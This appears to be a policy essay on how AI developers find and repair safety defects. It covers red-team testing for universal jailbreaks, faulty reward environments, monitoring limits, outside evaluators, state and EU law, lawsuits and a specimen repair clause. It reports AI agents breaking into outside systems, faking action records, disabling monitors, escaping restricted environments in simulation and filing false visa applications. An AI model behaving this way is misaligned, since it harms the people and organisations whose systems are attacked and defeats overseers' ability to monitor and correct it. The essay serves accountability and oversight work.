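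The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in this way from May 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. OpenAI gave them versions of its models without some of the usual protections, let them read its monitors' chains of thought, and switched off individual safeguards so they could test the rest separately.

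The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software or how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

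Such testing measures how much effort an attack takes, which is more informative than a failure rate when an opponent is choosing the requests. But test cases become less useful once a developer has used them to improve its system. OpenAI measured its monitors against the jailbreaks that the institute had found, and improved the monitors. Those jailbreaks can still show whether an old weakness has returned, but they no longer show how the system handles new attacks. An outside tester therefore needs to keep some variants secret and write more after each repair.

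#### Auditing the process

Nuclear plant operators have to find the cause of a serious defect as well as correct it. For an AI model, finding the cause usually means examining the training process.

By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were creating training environments (the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning) faster than they could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating or could not be solved honestly, and the company had traced the exposure of chains of thought to several configuration errors. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and required each repaired one to pass a new review before staff could use it again.

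The freeze resembles a nuclear restart condition, except that Anthropic both set and applied the standard. Some flaws remained despite the freeze. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training for longer. It suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to later incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

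To test whether faulty environments cause such behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is stronger evidence about the cause than finding bad environments and bad behaviour in the same company, because Anthropic changed the training environments and observed the effect on behaviour. But the experiment does not show how much the repair reduced the problem in the models that customers use.

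Some process checks can be automated. To see whether a scoring system is reading chains of thought when it should not, Redwood Research suggests altering only the chain of thought in a random episode and seeing whether the score changes. A computer could repeat this for thousands of episodes, making it practical to look for faults as rare as 1 in 10,000, which a person reading 100 episodes would almost certainly miss.

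#### Watching the system in use

Real use includes situations that testers did not think of. Tarre reports that OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access to its long-task model. During that time, the company also adjusted the controls to interrupt users less often. That was reasonable, since people tend to ignore or switch off a monitor that interrupts them constantly, but it made the controls somewhat different from the ones OpenAI had started with.

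Monitoring counts only the failures it detects. If a monitor catches a share d of failures and reports none in n uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(n × d). For a monitor that catches half of all failures, 30,000 sessions with none reported give a limit of 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a monitor that catches every failure. Nobody knows d exactly, and it may fall as models improve. METR found that agents had successfully faked some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although every example it found was a small test. OpenAI has also disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

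Even a large review can miss a failure simply because it leaves out some records. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found that its models had broken into three companies' systems. It later discovered that it had left out a set of sessions containing a fourth incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

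METR tested for this gap in its own investigation. It tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the agents in its records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A developer could do the same before closing a repair by checking whether the reviewed records contain everything in a separate log.

### What outside evaluators could check

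With enough access, an outside evaluator could produce all four kinds of evidence. It could test both the old and repaired models on the original failure, write secret variants of that failure, inspect the training environments and sample the monitoring records. It would need to return after the repair, because an evaluator who leaves once the defect is found can't show whether the repair worked.

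METR's August 2026 investigation at OpenAI did not examine whether the company's planned repairs would be effective. Three researchers spent six days on the premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Their seven agreed questions concerned what the agents had done and why. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. METR had recently argued that investigators should ask whether planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, according to The Decoder, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

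The researchers could not run the main model involved either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access. Locking away a dangerous model is a sensible way to make it safe, but it prevents evaluators from trying to reproduce the failure on that model. A developer could keep a sealed copy that evaluators may run under strict supervision.

The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticised OpenAI for setting the terms of the researchers' review. But METR reports that OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. As of October, METR and Redwood Research had not verified the repairs OpenAI said it had made after their separate review of its monitoring, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

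OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, they may see training data, source code, monitoring systems and model versions saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. These projects could reveal a failed repair, but ITPro doesn't describe any assignment to confirm that OpenAI has fixed a particular defect.

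In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge. In September, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic, which was offering evaluators the same access as employees.

#### Who decides what evaluators may publish

An evaluator's finding does little to make a company fix a defect if the company can suppress the finding. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. For the August investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR could describe the terms of its access and state whether important information was missing.

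Anthropic had similar powers over a review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclosed that the company could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic has since loosened its terms. In October it gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design. Under separate terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information,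 but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Some redactions protect the public, since details of an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker. The evaluator can still publish the date it reported the defect, whether it has retested the repair and whether the repair passed. Apollo's terms with OpenAI partly provide for this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

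Formal rights do not remove all of a company's influence. METR took no payment for the August investigation, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for being open about this, but a lift examiner with a legal right of entry would not have the same worry.

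#### The October dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean and which are missing. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers in the summer. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

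OpenAI said that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors.

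The three researchers dispute their dismissals. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied leaking information to the press about a model design that would be harder to monitor.

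The Hans India later repeated a report that security officers investigating the leak had found disappearing messages turned on in the researchers' Signal chats. These can hide a breach of policy, but people also use them to keep sensitive conversations secure. OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing the details, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

The dismissals could make outside checks harder whichever side is right. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening. OpenAI says it encourages such conversations, but staff who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. Clear written permission would help. When Anthropic hired METR to investigate its own incidents in September, it agreed to let employees give the investigators confidential information.

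Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive about what can be published afterwards. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

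## What the law requires AI developers to fix, and by when

No American law written for frontier developers requires them to repair a safety defect by a set date. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents, publish their safety policies and follow them. The European Union's AI Act does require repairs, in one case within 15 working days, but the EU has postponed some of these duties.

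Most of the deadlines in these laws are for reporting faults. Repairing them is a separate duty, so a company can report a fault on time and then leave it in place.

| Law | Deadline to report an incident | Deadline to repair | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Usually 15 days | "Immediately", or at most 15 working days once an authority orders it | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, and a ban on the product |
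| EU, the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | None, unless the European Commission sets one | The Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | None | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | None | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | 72 hours | None | A yearly auditor from 2028, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

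### The European Union

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many AI systems according to their use. Systems that rank job applicants or help decide who gets a loan, for example, count as high-risk. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

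"Immediately" is stricter than the "promptly" of American nuclear rules, but it is no easier to measure. Under Article 79, however, if a national authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period the authority sets. That period can't exceed 15 working days, or fewer if another EU product law sets a shorter limit. If the company does not act in time, the authority must restrict the system or take it off the national market.

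This is the closest that AI law comes to a reactor's completion time, because it sets a safe state and a time limit that the company cannot extend. But the time limit applies only after the authority has investigated, which could take months. Fifteen working days may also be too short to repair a model, since Anthropic needed about a month in 2026 just to rebuild its training environments. If the repair took longer than the limit, the company would have to withdraw the system or switch off the dangerous function until the repair was ready.

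The high-risk rules, including Article 20, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. This was mainly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The date for Article 79 did not change, but an authority cannot use it to enforce high-risk requirements that do not apply yet.

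The European Commission enforces separate rules for general-purpose models like GPT-6 Astra, which do not count as high-risk merely because they are powerful. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious concern. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that fails to comply with a request. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not change them.

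Article 93 sets no repair period, so the Commission would have to write one into each request. Under the same article, if a developer offers during talks to reduce a risk, the Commission can issue a decision making the offer binding, much as the NRC can turn a nuclear operator's commitment into a legal obligation.

The act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included research models that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could have ordered OpenAI to fix them.

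### Two deadlines from 2023

Regulators set deadlines for AI fixes before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. In April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until 30 April to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, offer a way to correct or delete false statements about them, and ask new users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

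A proper age-verification system would take longer, so the authority required a plan by 31 May and a working system by 30 September. As at Fort Calhoun, the company could restart after finishing the urgent work and do the rest on a schedule. But the urgent work was mostly notices, forms and settings, which an official could check by opening the website, and OpenAI did not have to show that the model itself behaved differently.

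China came closer to setting a deadline for repairing a model. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI. Under the draft, a company that learned its service had produced prohibited content would have had to filter it and, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again, for example by retraining. The final rules, in force since August 2023, still require companies to correct the model and report the problem, but "promptly" instead of within three months.

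The draft sensibly distinguished an interim measure (the filter) from the repair (the retraining), but its standard for the repair was flawed. No number of clean trials can prove that a model will never produce something again, so a company could have retrained its model thoroughly and still broken the rule. The draft targeted content that the Chinese state bans, including political content, so it is also a poor guide to which safety defects deserve a deadline.

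### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A California Legislature analysis describes it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual harm, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

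Under this definition, lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported. Nobody was hurt, but METR found that agents had faked some of the records of their actions. Anthropic's exposure of chains of thought to its reward system would almost certainly not qualify. A developer can therefore know of a serious defect without having to fix it or file an incident report with the state.

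SB 53 could enforce a repair deadline indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that promised in its framework to fix certain flaws within 30 days could be fined for taking 60. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers also have a reason to leave repair dates out, since any date they include becomes legally binding.

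The law does provide one way to track repairs inside the company. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. The company must update an employee who makes such a report every month on its investigation and on what it has done, and it must normally show the reports and responses to its directors and officers every quarter. An employee who knows that nothing has changed can then go to the attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate.

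#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same size thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one did, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company therefore can't postpone its report simply by continuing to investigate.

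New York, like California, can fine a large developer for breaking the developer's own framework. It can also charge $1,000 for each day that certain filings are missing or false. This is the only penalty in the act that grows with time, as the penalty for flying an unrepaired aircraft does, and it applies only to filings. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review companies' frameworks, so someone outside the industry may at least notice if a framework contains no repair dates.

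Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

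Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went through the Senate, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any important departure from the rules on frameworks and transparency, along with any recommendations. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

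The audit section doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, which is different from checking whether a particular repair worked. An auditor who visits once a year could miss several generations of models. But if a framework contained repair dates, an Illinois auditor would have to report whether the company had met them.

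#### Whether the fines are large enough

The state fines are small compared with the value of a launch. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to defer a repair, keeping the schedule was worth $20 million a week and the expected loss from an accident was $5 million. Even if a $3 million fine were certain, it would raise the expected cost of deferring the repair to only $8 million, so the company would still gain by deferring.

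The European maximum could change that decision. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million. A 2% chance of paying it adds $18 million to the expected cost of waiting, which brings the total to $23 million and makes the repair worthwhile. Regulators often impose less than the maximum, but an American attorney general might count several violations in one case, or sue under an older law with heavier consequences.

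### The suits against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under consumer protection and public nuisance law instead of SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

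Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, test and develop its models safely, and pay for its violations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question. That could be a much heavier penalty than a $1 million fine, because OpenAI would lose what it gained by not waiting.

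To be enforceable as a repair deadline, a court order to develop models "safely" would have to name the defects, the tests and the dates. Courts can write orders that detailed, often after the two sides have negotiated the terms, but it usually takes time.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. Its argument has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. On 22 November, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta defended the suit, but mentioned no ruling.

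Florida's request is more specific. The state sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Most of the demands listed in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) concern children and advertising, but the first would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval".

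Under such an order, OpenAI would have needed someone else's approval to restart training on 1 October. But the demand covers every new model, however harmless, and the published list doesn't specify who would approve a model or what standard it would have to meet.

According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that the state only has to show that it is likely to win, without separately proving that waiting would cause irreparable harm. That would make an early order easier to get. However, the Florida law behind the motion provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state". OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* doubts that such an injunction could control development outside Florida.

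OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction as a request by the state and mentioned no decision.

Both states rely partly on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive, and Uthmeier quotes Altman telling the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models they can't keep under control. Suits like these can give some legal force to a promise that no safety law covers, but they could also lead companies to promise less.

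### Federal policy

The federal government can get a product withdrawn. In June 2026 it put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. They had also asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak, and the White House's David Sacks said the company had been less than cooperative.

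This was much more forceful for Anthropic than any state law. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they don't define what counts as a repaired jailbreak. Anthropic had to work that out with officials in daily meetings after the models were offline. When a government decides case by case, it can act quickly, but a company can't know in advance how long it will have to repair a defect or what evidence will be enough.

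#### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it says that companies should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that problems are fixed;
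- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and also makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord mentions repair twice, but it sets no deadline and creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord says that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time".

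Ten days later, the administration sounded much firmer. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had misused government systems, including by filing false visa applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded on 9 October that companies must report such incidents immediately and take "swift, decisive action". It called this process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, pointed out that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that refused.

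The statement also combines two duties for companies: to remedy the harm to the people and agencies affected, and to add safeguards against a repeat of the failure. A company could do the first within days, for example by withdrawing the visa applications and apologising, but take months over the second. The statement sets no deadline for either except "immediately".

#### The October practices

On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to (summarised in National Law Review, 2026). Under these practices, before restarting, a developer should rebuild its systems from verified versions, patch or report the flaws the agent exploited, and confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example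 by replaying it, and record the decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted.

These are good restart conditions. Replaying the agents' earlier activity might have shown OpenAI in July that rebuilding its tool was not enough. Under the practices, developers should also preserve model weights and logs for investigators.

But they are voluntary, and the developer's leadership decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They specify what a developer should finish before restarting but set no limit on how long it may keep running a model with a known defect that has not yet caused an incident.

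### Testing the accord against foreign-investment rules

The US government already makes enforceable safety agreements with private companies in another field. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can require the companies to accept conditions if a deal threatens national security. By law, the conditions must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

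*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire essay by a former leader of a CFIUS team, applies this test to the accord. It argues that the accord fails because nothing in it compels the companies to change their behaviour or alters their commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly.

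The criticism is strongest on enforcement, since the accord provides no penalty. It is also right about repairs, because the accord sets no deadline for them, so a company that has left a fault in place for a year can still say it is working on it. Other parts of the accord would be easier to verify. Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an external auditor or set up a board committee, even if the auditor's findings stay private.

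Companies accept CFIUS's conditions because they want approval for a deal that the president could otherwise block, but an AI developer needs no comparable approval to train a model. Changing "should" to "will" would make the accord clearer, but the White House would still need something to withhold from a company that broke it.

#### The case for starting with voluntary rules

Voluntary rules can be adopted faster than laws. The voluntary White House accord came nine days after an OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor negotiated changes, and the law will take effect about 19 months after the vote. Voluntary rules are also easier to correct, which matters because early rules may be wrong. The EU, for example, set dates for high-risk systems before the technical standards existed.

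They can also become harder to ignore over time. The National Law Review article expects the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care, and to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that restarted without checking its containment might then have to explain to a court why it ignored the government's advice. This is plausible, but such a case would usually come after someone had been harmed, and a judge could still decide that the practices were only advice.

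The main objection to voluntary rules is that the companies most likely to follow them are the ones that least need them. Just Security argued that a June 2026 order, which set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release, cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". A company's willingness may also change from one month to the next, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests.

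Cooperation also carries an antitrust risk. The accord commits competitors to meet and agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies would face less risk from such suits if they were obeying a law than if they agreed among themselves to wait.

Congress is considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for independent evaluation and stronger internal risk management. A federal law could replace the state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, a month after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

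## How a binding deadline for an AI developer could be written, and how it could misfire

Researchers have proposed several ways to hold AI developers to their safety promises. The proposals include useful checks on whether a repair worked, but much less detail about when it must be finished.

### What existing proposals provide

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims at four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers in general, and say the most advanced developers should reach the second soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

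The second level would suit repairs better than the first, because it gives auditors more non-public information and covers the whole company. A fault in training may not be visible in the finished product. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true, so a confirmed repair would need a new check if the developer rebuilt the system. But none of their eight design principles sets a deadline for a company to repair what an auditor finds.

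Engineers in other industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They often also keep a hazard log to track dangers and allocate the work of reducing them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend both for frontier AI. They criticise existing AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release, and say the argument should begin during development. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the documents rubber-stamp a decision. Their account of hazard logs covers allocating the work but not deadlines for finishing it.

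A third approach relies on the courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal weight in the US, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent considers what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In a 1932 case, a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, although going without one was common practice. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A court could make the same comparison for a developer that skipped a cheap repair, but it would not decide how quickly the developer should have acted until someone had been harmed.

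Kierans and colleagues also suggest limiting the liability of developers that obtain a safety certificate, as US law does for nuclear operators. The limit could persuade companies to document their decisions properly. But it would also reduce what a developer loses in an accident, which makes deferring repairs more attractive unless the certificate requires them by a set date.

Published ratings require the fewest resources of these tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 51%, so developers could raise their scores substantially without new research. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as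 important as pausing development. But ratings like these assess what a company has written, so a developer could raise its score by adding a repair date that it later misses.

An audit has a similar weakness if the developer writes the standard. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's SB 53, while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the thinner one. In American financial reporting, an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Someone other than the developer also needs to set the terms of a repair deadline.

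### A specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration that no developer has adopted, and its numbers are starting points. It addresses a persistent defect, found at both Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the reward system sees a model's chain of thought. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that the defect had affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and aimed to bring the rate below 0.1%.

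In the clause, the "checker" is an outside evaluator and the "enforcer" is whoever can penalise the developer. An "affected model" is one trained with the fault, or one built from such a model or trained on its outputs.

1. The clause applies as soon as an employee, an automated detector or the checker reports evidence that a reward system received any of a model's chain of thought. The developer must send the report to the checker the same day and put one manager in charge of the repair.
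2. The repair must restore this condition: no reward system receives a chain of thought, or a summary of one, in any training environment.
3. The developer has 14 days from the report to make the repair and obtain the checker's confirmation.
4. Within 24 hours, the developer must remove from training every environment known to have the fault. Until the checker confirms the repair, the developer must monitor affected models through their actions and may not release a new one.
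5. If the checker has not confirmed the repair after 14 days, the developer must also stop training affected models.
6. To close the repair, the developer must explain the cause and correct every environment that shares it. The checker must then find no exposure in 30,000 random training episodes and another 10,000 from the last tenth of training. The developer must also show that the repair has not made cheating easier to reward.
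7. Closing the repair does not clear the affected models. The developer must retrain each one from a version saved before the fault, or apply for a time-limited acceptance of the remaining risk.
8. The enforcer appoints the checker, who must respond within three days. The checker may publish the date of the report, the deadline and whether the repair passed.
9. Only the enforcer may extend the deadline, once, by up to 14 days. It must publish the reason, the interim measures and the new date within two days.
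10. A change to this clause does not apply to a defect that someone has already reported.

The 14 days start when the defect is reported so that further investigation can't delay the deadline. One exposed episode triggers the clause, since a low overall rate can hide a fault that is common in one kind of task. The clause names a manager because Redwood Research guesses that nobody at Anthropic had responsibility across its many groups for preventing the leak.

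Redwood Research estimated that a process to catch these errors would take a couple of person-weeks, which suggests that a small team could finish within 14 days. A more widespread fault could take longer. Anthropic took about a month to rebuild its training environments, roughly as long as the clause allows with the extension.

During the 14 days, the developer can continue training in environments that appear sound. It can't release a new affected model, just as a nuclear operator can briefly keep a reactor running with a failed generator but can't start up a reactor in that condition. Models that customers already use stay available. Redwood Research, writing about Mythos Preview, judged that the main harm so far was less reason to trust the chains of thought of models that were not very dangerous. For a far more capable model, the enforcer might also require the developer to withdraw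 it.

The definition of an affected model is broad because later models may inherit the damage. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. The broad definition makes the clause expensive to follow, because Anthropic could find that most of its recent models were affected, and it would then have to retrain them or justify the remaining risk.

The larger sample in item 6 can rule out a fault rate above about 1 in 10,000. The smaller one is included because one of Anthropic's errors occurred mostly near the end of training. If a leak affected 0.005% of all episodes, all in the last tenth, the 30,000 random episodes would miss it 22% of the time. The rate within the last tenth would be 0.05%, so the extra 10,000 episodes from that tenth would miss it less than 1% of the time.

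The checker could plant a random string in each chain of thought and search the reward system's input for it. This finds copied text even if it barely affects the score. A summary of the reasoning might omit the string, so the checker should also use the test Redwood Research proposed, which alters the reasoning to see whether the score changes. That test is less sensitive. OpenAI compared scores given with and without access to the chain of thought, and Redwood Research concluded that the comparison could not rule out a difference in 1% of cases.

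Item 10 covers a developer that rewrites a rule while that rule is delaying its work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi argues that companies must be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but that the bar for doing so should be much higher when a decision is pending. The clause still lets the parties correct a bad rule for future defects.

### Four ways the clause could misfire

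#### Staff avoid recognising the defect

Holden Karnofsky helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have triggered a costly pause. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but wanted to remove the pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the change.

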